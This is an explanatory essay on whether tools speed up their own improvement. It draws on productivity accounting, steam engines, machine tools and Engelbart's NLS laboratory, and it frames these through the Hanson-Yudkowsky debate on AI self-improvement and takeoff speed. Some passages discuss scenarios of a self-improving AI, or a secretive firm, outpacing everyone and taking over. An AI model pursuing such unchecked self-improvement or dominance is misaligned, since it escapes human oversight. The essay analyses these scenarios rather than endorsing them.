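# Do better tools speed up the making of better tools? Computing, productivity and the rate of innovation

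## Productivity, growth rates and the question in dispute

Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. Computers raise it for accountants and architects, and also for the people who design computers and write software, so they may speed up the making of better tools. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how large this effect is, and about whether it fades, adds a steady amount to growth or makes growth accelerate.

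An engineer whose new spreadsheet saves her an hour a day can spend that hour on another drawing or on improving the spreadsheet. If she chooses the drawing, her firm gets one more drawing a day for as long as she keeps the spreadsheet. If she improves the spreadsheet, it may then save her an hour and ten minutes, and she faces the same choice again. A firm full of people who choose drawings becomes richer once. If they keep choosing the spreadsheet instead, the result depends on how much each improvement helps them make the next one, which can't be worked out from the first hour saved.

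The best-known argument over this question ran on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Their main subject was whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, but Hanson began with ordinary tools. He asked why no team of toolmakers had ever pulled far ahead of the rest of the economy by improving its own tools, and offered Douglas Engelbart's computing laboratory of the 1960s as the nearest attempt. Yudkowsky replied that computers help with only part of the work of improving computers, and the two then disputed how much more an office worker gets done with a computer. Hanson expected gradual progress because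 he thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own way of thinking would introduce a new kind of feedback, and that its progress would either stall or take off within weeks or hours.

### What the productivity figures count

The official American definitions come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a handbook of methods. Labour productivity is the ratio of real (inflation-adjusted) output to hours worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. Capital deepening is growth in the amount or quality of tools and equipment per worker, which the Bureau tracks as capital per hour of work. In its glossary, the Bureau describes capital assets as "productive tools" and counts intellectual property among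 them, and the handbook specifically lists software.

One approximate equation ties the quantities together:

*growth in labour productivity ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in labour composition)*

The shares are the fractions of the value of output that go to capital and to labour. Labour composition is an index of the workforce's skills and experience. Suppose output per hour in some industry rises by 3% in a year, while capital per hour rises by 5% and labour composition by 1%, and capital's share is 30%. Capital deepening then accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the 3% growth, and better-qualified workers account for 0.7. The remaining 0.8 is TFP growth.

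Because TFP is a remainder, it reflects better management and economies of scale as well as new technology. The calculation assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output.

In these accounts, the engineer's spreadsheet counts as capital. If its return matches its cost and she uses the hour it saves to produce more drawings, labour productivity rises but TFP may not. A rise in output per hour is therefore weak evidence that people have begun to use better tools to improve other tools. It shows that people have better or more equipment, but not how they use the time it saves.

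### A higher level or a faster rate

A level effect is a one-time rise in output or productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. The table compares a one-time gain of 20% with an extra 1% a year, starting from an index of 100 and trend growth of 1.5% a year.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
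| Trend only, 1.5% a year | 100 | 116 | 211 |
| One-time gain of 20%, then 1.5% a year | 120 | 139 | 253 |
| No initial gain, 2.5% a year | 100 | 128 | 344 |

The extra 1% a year takes almost nineteen years to catch up with the one-time gain, but after fifty years it is far ahead.

With real tools, level effects are harder to distinguish from growth effects because a level effect arrives gradually. If firms take ten years to adopt the tool behind the 20% gain, productivity rises by about 1.8% a year on top of the trend. Growth is then roughly 3.4% for a decade, faster than in the bottom row of the table, before returning to 1.5%. Anyone who looked only at that decade would mistake the level effect for a strong growth effect.

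The Solow model, the standard theory of growth through capital, has the same pattern. In Gregory Mankiw's Macmillan textbook, an economy that starts to save more grows rapidly for a time, then slows down as it settles at a higher level of income. HET Website's *The Solow Paradox* extends the result to a one-time improvement in the production function (the relation between capital and output), which also leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

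American productivity figures are hard to interpret. In a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson puts labour productivity growth at nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004, about 1.5% in the 2010s and about 2.2% since mid-2022, and says that TFP followed the same course. A ten-year level effect from computers and the internet could have produced the boom and the slowdown that followed, but so could other causes. Syverson calculates that if growth stayed at 2.2% rather than 1.5% for a decade, GDP per person would end up 7% higher. He thinks it is too early to tell whether AI caused the recent acceleration, which began when investment in AI was still small.

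A forecast can include both a one-time rise in the level of output and a lasting rise in its growth rate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075. Once adoption is complete, growth returns to its trend except for a lasting increase of 0.04 percentage points a year, which arises because AI shifts activity towards sectors whose productivity was already growing faster. This increase is a growth effect in the strict sense, but a minor one, compounding to about 2% over fifty years.

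A larger growth effect needs a source of continuing improvement. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a paper summary on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes two candidates. The first is "inventions in the method of invention", which make research and development more efficient. The second is general purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The summary finds suggestive evidence that generative AI is both. An improved tool for designing tools is a small-scale invention in the method of invention, so how the engineer chooses to use her hour matters more than the hour itself.

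### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

In one of the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky uses the example of a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who uses the interest to buy more of the same bonds at the same price earns compound interest. If each bond costs $100, the first owner takes 10 years to receive interest equal to the original investment, while the second doubles the investment in about seven.

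A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. If the owner puts the interest in a drawer, her $100 becomes $200 after ten years, but the next doubling takes twenty years and the one after that forty. The accumulated interest is *y = mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is the number of years.

If the interest is reinvested at 10%, the amount grows exponentially, doubling every seven years and a little more. The amount added each year is proportional to the amount already there, or *dy/dt = my*, where *m* is now the interest rate.

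Hyperbolic growth is like earning an interest rate that rises in proportion to wealth, say 10% at $100, 20% at $200 and 40% at $400. The equation is *dy/dt = my²*, where *y* is wealth and *m* is a constant. The first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so wealth becomes infinite at year ten. No real process reaches infinity, because materials, energy or customers run short first. A hyperbolic curve can therefore describe a process for a while, but it must fail by the date at which it becomes infinite.

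Yudkowsky used the word "recursion" for the change from spending interest to reinvesting it, after which the rate of progress depends on the progress already made rather than only on time. He did not believe such simple equations could describe a self-improving AI, but he used them to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue once this feedback began.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the three shapes by an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology itself gets 1% better. If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate rises as the technology advances, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Below 1, the growth rate falls, which they call fizzling out, although the technology may keep improving indefinitely, just as the money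 in the drawer keeps growing. The test applies with outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, held constant. This condition matters because a technology can grow exponentially for decades simply because more people work on it every year.

### The gain ratio

A cruder measure is the gain ratio, *k*, which is the size of each improvement relative to the one that made it possible. If the first improvement raises productivity by 10% and *k* is 0.5, the next adds 5% and the one after that 2.5%. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, which is a level effect. If *k* is 1, every improvement adds 10%, and after twenty of them productivity is 6.7 times its starting level. If *k* is 1.1, the improvements are 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on, and after twenty productivity is 134 times its starting level.

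Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimising compiler run on itself to illustrate a low ratio. Such a compiler translates programs into faster machine code. Suppose the first run makes the compiler 20% faster, and it uses the extra speed to search for further optimisations. The next version is then 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain approaches a limit of 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2. He called the assumption behind the arithmetic unrealistic, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

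Yudkowsky took the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team brought a pile of uranium and graphite to a *k* of 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. In a simple count of neutron generations, the two values are hard to tell apart at first. After a hundred generations, the number of neutrons has grown by 6% or shrunk by 6%. After ten thousand, it has grown four-hundredfold or fallen to a quarter of one per cent of its starting value. A generation of neutrons lasts an instant, but a generation of chips or software takes months or years, so an observer of tools may see only a few generations. Yudkowsky thought the analogy inexact. Uranium atoms split in the same way every time, but nobody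 can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so a gain ratio for tools can only be an average over different improvements, and it may change over time.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a present-day counterpart to *k* for AI, the "recursive reproduction number". It is the boost that better AI gives to research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and release, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1. In his basic model, extra money and researchers speed up progress without changing this number, so progress can be fast when it is below 1 or slow when it is above 1. The length of a development cycle also matters, because a gain must be built into the next system before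 it can help build the one after. Because research gets harder as a field advances, a number above 1 can fall below it again, and gains then stop growing from cycle to cycle.

### Why the answer matters for AI

An AI system that does AI research is both the researcher and the tool, so the time it saves goes into making better tools. Its developers still have to ask how much a better tool speeds up the research as a whole, including the parts that depend on people or computing power.

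Much of the planning for advanced AI depends on the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why. If AI improves gradually, people can test weaker systems before stronger ones exist, and governments have time to react. If it improves suddenly, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who later argued the gradual side, forecast that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling now takes about 25 years, so he too expects growth to accelerate enormously. On this point, the two sides differ over how abruptly the acceleration comes.

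Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether AI now speeds up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, and find that a one-point rise would have to make AI research and development at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared. On these numbers, the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain the acceleration. The 9% estimate depends on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and they stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. They also see evidence that the feedback is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold in the near future.

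## Tools that improve each other, from steam engines to machine tools

Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?", published on 12 November 2008 and later reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, is about an imaginary company that secretly improves its own tools until it can take over the world. Hanson began with ordinary toolmaking. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Some of these relations form a loop, in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A. Such a loop is a tool aid cycle, and Hanson thought that these cycles contribute to growth all the time.

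He expected tools to improve especially fast when the cycle is short and the aid is strong. For example, suppose each link in a cycle takes five years to pass on 80% of a gain. A two-link cycle then returns 64% of the gain after ten years, while a four-link cycle returns 41% after twenty. A first improvement of 10% eventually grows to about 31% in the two-link cycle but only 18% in the four-link cycle.

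Hanson called a burst of this kind a storm of mutual improvement. He wrote that storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed world growth rates for long. He didn't argue for either claim in the post, but ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had given a reason for the first. Most production needs land, energy, machines, several sorts of skilled labour, distribution and official approval, so a huge improvement in one of these usually makes the product only a little cheaper. If generating electricity cost almost nothing, he argued, the economy would gain little in the short term, because most of a customer's bill pays for moving the electricity. An input that keeps lagging behind the others becomes a bottleneck. A tool cycle 's own success leads to this, because as its tools improve, they account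 for a smaller share of the remaining cost.

### Steam engines, coal and iron

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned coal to pump water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. This let miners dig deeper, and some of the extra coal fueled more engines. Steam engines and ironmaking also helped each other. In the mid-1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that bored cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's new engine. The first two engines of Watt's design started work in 1776. One drained a colliery, and the other blew air into Wilkinson's blast furnace, which made iron for more engines.

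Only part of this is aid in Hanson's sense. Wilkinson's boring machine counts because it made a better engine possible. An engine that drains a mine lets the country dig more coal and run more engines, but it doesn't make the next engine better. In growth accounting, adding such engines is capital deepening.

Fuel use gives a rough measure of how much the engines improved. According to Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, a Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour and Watt's engine burned 12.5. High-pressure engines burned 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Each step made engines about two and a half times as efficient, so by this measure the gain ratio was close to 1. However, each step took between fifty and eighty years, and at most two more of the same size were possible, because coal contains only enough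 energy for an engine to run on about a fifth of a pound per horsepower-hour at best.

Much of the improvement also came from outside the cycle. Arthur Woolf developed high-pressure engines for tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. Engineers on the coalfields, where engines and coal production were most closely linked, had less reason to save coal because it was cheap. Textile mills couldn't run high-pressure engines economically until the Lancashire boiler became available in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into raising the pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why higher pressure worked.

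### What steam added to growth

In the 2003 working paper of the same title, Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, estimated how much steam contributed to growth in British output per worker. He used the growth equation from the previous section and counted both additional engines and improvements in them. The figures are in percentage points per year.

| | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
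|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Watt patented his engine in 1769, but its main effect on productivity came about eighty years later. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

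The effect was also modest. Steam's contributions over the whole 150 years add up to about 21 percentage points, so by 1910 it had made British workers a little over a fifth more productive. It accounted for about a twentieth of the growth in output per worker in the early decades and roughly a third at its peak. Even the peak contribution was smaller than that of computing and communications equipment in the United States before 1990. The rise and fall looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity that took more than a century to arrive, although the figures stop before steam's effect was complete.

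The table omits steamships, which would mostly raise the last row because they needed the cheap, strong steel of the 1880s to lighten their hulls. The 2004 version includes them. The table's figures could also be too high. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without a new technology, people would have invested their money in something else at the normal return, so only the TFP part should count. On that view, the peak falls from 0.38 to 0.20.

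The most important omission for the question of tool cycles is spillovers, the benefits of steam to people who didn't pay for them. If a steam engine helps a workshop design a better lathe, the growth accounts credit the gain to some other part of the economy. Crafts reports a strong case in the literature that such spillovers were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been much larger after that, as steadier engines helped manufacturers concentrate production in bigger factories. He thinks counting them would strengthen his finding on timing, but nobody has measured them convincingly. His figures are good evidence that the direct gain from steam was small and late, but they can't show how much of the growth in other industries came from steam engines.

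### Machine tools that made machine tools

A machine tool is a power-driven machine that cuts metal, such as a lathe or a milling machine. Machine tools can directly help make better machine tools, because their own parts are pieces of cut metal. A lathe with a more accurate screw cuts more accurate screws, which go into the next lathe. But a machine also passes its errors on to whatever it makes, so machinists had to make improvements in every round by scraping surfaces flat by hand, making better gauges or changing the design.

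One such round began during the American Civil War. The Providence Tool Company, which made muskets, needed twist drills, and its workers had to file the spiral grooves by hand. In 1862 Joseph Brown, of the firm Brown & Sharpe, built a milling machine that cut them. The machine could also cut gears and the teeth of other cutting tools, so machine shops could use it to improve their own equipment. Grinding machines later let the shops finish hardened steel accurately, which further improved their cutters. Around 1900 a new tool steel that stayed hard when red-hot allowed much faster cutting than existing machines could withstand, so builders redesigned them with heavier frames and stronger drives.

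The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's classic account of this period, *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), traces how machine making became an industry of its own and carried techniques from one set of customers to the next. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to cut metal precisely, so a machine that solved a problem for one of them was often useful to the others. Their orders paid for improvements that the toolmakers could then use themselves. The cycle that looks closed on Hanson's graph therefore depended on outside customers for money and for problems to solve.

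The speed of this cycle is harder to establish. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, calls machine tools indispensable to the development of mechanised production between 1820 and 1930, but there is no set of estimates for them like the one Crafts made for steam. McDougall (1966) opens *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* with the formidable shortage of data on the industry. Economists generally credit special-purpose machine tools for the efficiency of nineteenth-century American manufacturing, whose workers produced roughly twice as much as English workers, but this difference in productivity between two countries does not show whether each generation of tools sped up the making of the next.

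### Hanson's three growth modes

Ten years before the debate, Hanson had tried to count the great accelerations from data. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits curves to world product, the total output of the world economy, over two million years. For nearly all of that time no records of output exist, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, assuming that faster population growth meant higher output per person. Hanson kept most of De Long's figures but replaced those from before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The series has 54 points.

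His simplest model treats world product as a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate from the beginning. A fast-growing term can start out far too small to notice and still overtake all the others in the end. The version he preferred combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* in a more flexible way:

*C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)*

The number *a* controls how abrupt the change is. At 1 the formula is a plain sum, at very high values the faster mode takes over at once, and near zero the transition drags on. Hanson's fit gave 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for that of industry. He explained the difference by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. The two models give these doubling times for world product:

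| Mode | Sum of exponentials | Flexible combination |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the flexible model, each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if the pattern repeated, a new mode would arrive within the next century, with the economy doubling about every two weeks. He called the suggestion fantastic, but added that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. The simpler model gives a next doubling time of anywhere from less than three weeks to four years, which shows that three or four past cases are too few for a precise forecast.

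Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicts that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The flexible model predicts a 22-fold rise. Growth since 2000 has fit both models less well. The flexible model's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, and the economy should by now be speeding up towards that rate. World product instead took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than even the simpler model's 15. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth in the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-term trend.

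The early data are less reliable than the good fit suggests. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long used the same book for that period, and Hanson took his figures from De Long, so much of the evidence for a farming mode with a doubling time of about 900 years rests on that paragraph.

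### Steps or a smooth curve

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, doubts that the steps are needed at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single curve with random shocks, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

*growth rate = s × y^B*

Here *y* is world product and *s* is a constant, and his full model adds a term for depreciation. He estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. In his model, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations around a long acceleration. The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. On this account, the feedback has operated throughout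 history and needs no rare event to start it.

Roodman's curve predicts that output will become infinite, with 2047 as the median year. He doesn't take this literally, and he points out that output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which his curve doesn't explain.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano argued for the continuous curve, partly because Hanson's models each have eight adjustable parameters and so should fit better whether or not they are true. He added that three exponentials fit the most reliable data, those after 1500, very badly, and he suspected that people take the steps seriously only because school history books describe two revolutions. He accepted that the earlier data were weak. If the population estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration between the centuries before that date and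 those after it may vanish. Garfinkel replied that Hanson's series was the neatest alternative to the continuous curve, but he thought a third possibility was more likely, in which growth before industry was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling.

Roodman mostly sided with Christiano but conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes, because his own model, using data only up to 1700, gives about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. He also noted that Hanson's steps imply ever-faster growth, as the smooth curve does, because each new mode would arrive sooner than the last. The industrial acceleration is certain, but whether earlier growth rose in steps or along a smooth curve is unsettled, and the choice between them depends more on prior expectations than on the data.

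### Whether rare accelerations mean weak loops

Suppose all the same that Hanson's count is right. It is tempting to conclude that tool cycles are weak, but steady growth is what a fairly strong cycle with a gain ratio below 1 would produce. Imagine that discoveries unrelated to better tools raise productivity by *s* per cent a year, and that the gain ratio is *k*. If one ignores the delays, total growth is:

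*growth = s / (1 − k)*

An economy with *s* = 2 and *k* = 0, one with *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, and one with *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.9 all grow at 2% a year. In the third, nine-tenths of growth comes from feedback, yet the growth rate never changes. The three economies differ only when something alters the feedback. If a new tool raises *k* by 0.05, growth rises to 2.1% in the first economy, 2.2% in the second and 4% in the third.

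The rarity of accelerations is therefore evidence that *k* has seldom stayed above 1 for the world economy as a whole. It does little to show whether *k* is usually near zero or near 1, because feedback that has been running for centuries is already part of the trend. It also doesn't rule out strong feedback in a small sector. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. Such fast processes are common, but they rarely speed up the rest of the economy. In Hanson's view, they almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

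The way TFP grows between accelerations is more direct evidence of how strong the feedback usually is. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that the amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find the same additive pattern across countries and periods. If they are right, a more productive economy doesn't make larger gains merely because it is more productive. This counts against strong feedback in ordinary times, but not decisively, because better and cheaper tools show up partly as capital deepening, which TFP leaves out.

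Yudkowsky objected to the count. In a comment on Hanson's post, he wrote that we should expect an innovation that really looks much larger than farming to have at least as large an effect. On this view, the size of the new innovation matters more than the frequency of past cases. That is reasonable if anyone can judge the size in advance, but steam shows how hard this is. In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent and the year the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, a careful economist could have correctly put steam's contribution to growth at 0.02 percentage points a year.

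## Engelbart's laboratory and whether one group can keep the gains

Wilkinson, Watt, Woolf and the colliery owners each worked on part of the loop between steam engines, coal and iron. No single firm controlled all of it, and their customers and rivals learned from the results. UberTool, the company Hanson invented for his post, would run such a loop entirely in-house and keep outsiders from learning from it.

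Hanson asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists looking at UberTool's business plan. The company has chosen a set of tools that are good at improving each other, and it plans to spend millions of dollars using them to do so rapidly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and concentrates on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive. It stays hidden until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success on that scale might justify the investment, but Hanson wanted to know what could convince anyone that UberTool had such a chance.

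The next day Hanson offered the closest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, set out in the early 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. But Engelbart understood before almost anyone else that computer tools could improve each other in unusually short loops. He also knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for many years. Hanson thought the conditions could hardly have been better.

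### A plan to build tools for building tools

Engelbart (1986) begins his history, written for a computing conference, in 1951, by which time he had concluded that humanity's problems were growing faster than its ability to cope with them. He had once serviced radar consoles, and he pictured people thinking together at similar screens. He joined SRI in 1957, and in 1959 a small Air Force grant gave him time to work out a theory.

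Engelbart set out the theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the Air Force. He wanted to help people understand complex problems faster and better, and solve some that had seemed insoluble. He saw a computer and its user's language, methods and training as one system, so a new machine was a reason to redesign the rest. Under his research plan, the researchers would use their results to improve how they worked, which he called a "basic regenerative feature" of the plan.

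Engelbart came to call this bootstrapping. The team was to choose innovations that would also add most to its ability to make further ones, much as the engineer keeps improving her spreadsheet. It therefore concentrated on documents, because they contained its own plans and arguments, and then on tools for working together at a distance. The staff were the first users of the tools they built.

Engelbart struggled to find money. In 1961 one agency turned him down, saying Palo Alto was so far from the centres of computing expertise that he would never find enough good programmers. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding the work in early 1963, but the first year produced little. The only suitable small computer the team knew of cost well over $100,000 and had a memory of about 8,000 words. After a crash, someone had to reload the program from punched paper tape. An unexpected offer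 from NASA saved the project.

The result was the oN-Line System, or NLS. Its users wrote and rearranged structured text on a screen and followed links between documents, with one hand on a five-finger keyset and the other on a mouse, which the laboratory had invented. On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS for ninety minutes to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, over video links to his laboratory some thirty miles away. He also showed how his team used it to plan its work, manage its business and write the system's source code. The loop Hanson had in mind was in operation, since the programmers were using NLS to write its next version.

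### How the programme ended

Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that the team dispersed. Engelbart's own dates are later. He recalled about 18 staff in 1969 and about 45 in 1976, with significant support from ARPA and an Air Force research centre until 1977. But from 1974 the sponsors increasingly paid for applications that other organisations had specified, and his own line of research "virtually stopped". *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), which draws on the laboratory's internal memos, dates the end of ARPA's funding to 1974 and puts the team at some 30 people as early as 1969. By Engelbart's count, the laboratory had far more staff when his research stopped than when he gave his demonstration, so a staff shortage can't be the main reason it stopped.

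Bardini and Friedewald trace much of the trouble to Engelbart's decision in 1967 to volunteer to run the information centre for the ARPANET, ARPA's planned network linking its research contractors' computers. He hoped that people on the network would learn NLS and become a second, wider circle of users beyond his own staff. His staff took the news badly. Many of the contractors wanted only a library, and they preferred simpler electronic mail programs to the one in NLS.

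In 1970 and 1971 several people who had built NLS, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In 1972 Engelbart required the remaining staff to attend weekly discussion groups, where they complained of unclear goals and a drift from research into service. In a memo the next year, Richard Watson, a senior colleague, described the underlying conflict between the network's users, who needed a finished and stable service, and the researchers, who kept changing the system it ran on. SRI transferred the business to a computing company, Tymshare, in 1977.

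A team without customers would face a milder form of the same conflict. Engelbart's laboratory replaced each way of working as soon as its staff had got used to it, so they had to learn new roles and methods. Each round of improvement in a tool loop requires time for relearning, which reduces the gain.

### Whether the tools made the team faster

The best evidence that the laboratory's tools helped it build better tools comes from its 1970 rewrite of NLS for a new type of computer, the PDP-10. From one workstation, the programmers could write the new code using NLS on the old machine, translate it with their own compiler, and send it over the ARPANET to a PDP-10 at the University of Utah for testing. The new version was running by late 1970, with additional features. Engelbart recalled that the job took a "remarkably short time", and the team credited this partly to NLS and partly to the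 network.

This is a clear case of one version of a tool helping to make the next, but it is weak evidence of how much the earlier version helped. Engelbart was describing his own project fifteen years later, and he didn't estimate how long the job would have taken without NLS. ARPA had paid for the network and many other groups had helped to build it, so it wasn't a product of his laboratory using its own tools to make better ones.

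Other records show that the staff used the tools heavily, but heavy use doesn't show that they worked faster. The Journal, a permanent store of the laboratory's memos and documents inside NLS, collected more than 30,000 entries in five years, or about sixteen a day. The team also ran studies of pointing devices, which led to the mouse, but selecting a word on a screen is only a small part of the time needed to design a new system.

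If the gains had compounded strongly, the intervals between major advances should have become shorter. They did at first. The team needed more than five years to get from ARPA's first money to the demonstration, then about two more to add windows, electronic mail and the Journal and move to the new computer. But the first period included a lost year and the work of starting from nothing, so the shorter second period is weak evidence that the tools sped up the work. According to Bardini and Friedewald, the team's technical contribution to the ARPANET slowed significantly in 1972. Staff complained that year that the laboratory built things in a hurry and never went back to redesign them. But many of the people who knew the system best had gone to Xerox by then, so the slowdown is also weak evidence about the tools.

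A fair test would have given two similar teams the same programming job and let only one use NLS. Hanson concluded that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. The record supports him, because a team working several times as fast as others would have left clearer evidence, but a gain of 10% or 20% could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Why the laboratory did not pull ahead

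Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed any great idea. He thought that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart little. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. The later history of Engelbart's inventions fits this account fairly well. Xerox, Apple, Microsoft, the physics laboratory CERN and the browser company Netscape helped bring his ideas to the public through decades of trial and error. But PARC also made a large, deliberate change when it redesigned the interface to be easy to learn. Engelbart had never made this a priority, so he may have lacked one important insight as well as the thousands of small ones.

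Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but put more weight on where a group's progress comes from. A small team gets nearly all its better hardware, software and science from other people. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, and a new tool makes its own work 50% more productive, its total rate of progress rises by only 0.5%. He thought this gain would be negligible, since companies and universities routinely hold back their own scientists by more than 10%.

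He also compared the team with the outside world. In his example, the world has a thousand times as many brains as the team, and the team's first gain of 50% leads to a second of 10% and a third of 1%. The team then works about 1.67 times as fast, but the rest of the world still has about six hundred times its capacity. The team can keep its tools secret, which adds a small private advantage to the progress it gets from everyone else, or sell them and give many other people the same boost.

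The 1% was an illustration. Nobody has measured the true figure for Engelbart's laboratory, which was probably no higher. The team depended on outside manufacturers for its computers, including the expensive one with the paper tape and the later PDP-10, and could do nothing to make them cheaper or faster. Yudkowsky didn't think Engelbart would have succeeded even with his own chip factory and power station, because he considered the feedback from using computers to make computers too weak to keep *k* above 1. He also argued that better tools for handling text don't help with most of the work of thinking.

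Other writers blame the market. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*, an essay on the blog Macroresilience, quotes the PARC researcher Alan Kay, who compared NLS to a violin and said most people don't want to learn one. This could explain why ordinary buyers stayed away, but professionals might be expected to learn a difficult system if it made them much better at their jobs. The essay argues that their employers had no reason to pay for this, because an employer wants the best result from the worker and the machine together, and can often get it more cheaply by building the skill into the machine and hiring less skilled workers, who are easier to replace. In a comment on the essay, Gene Golovchinsky objected that the more demanding a task is, the more the interface should stay out of the way. If he is right, Engelbart could have made NLS easier to learn without making it less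 useful to experts.

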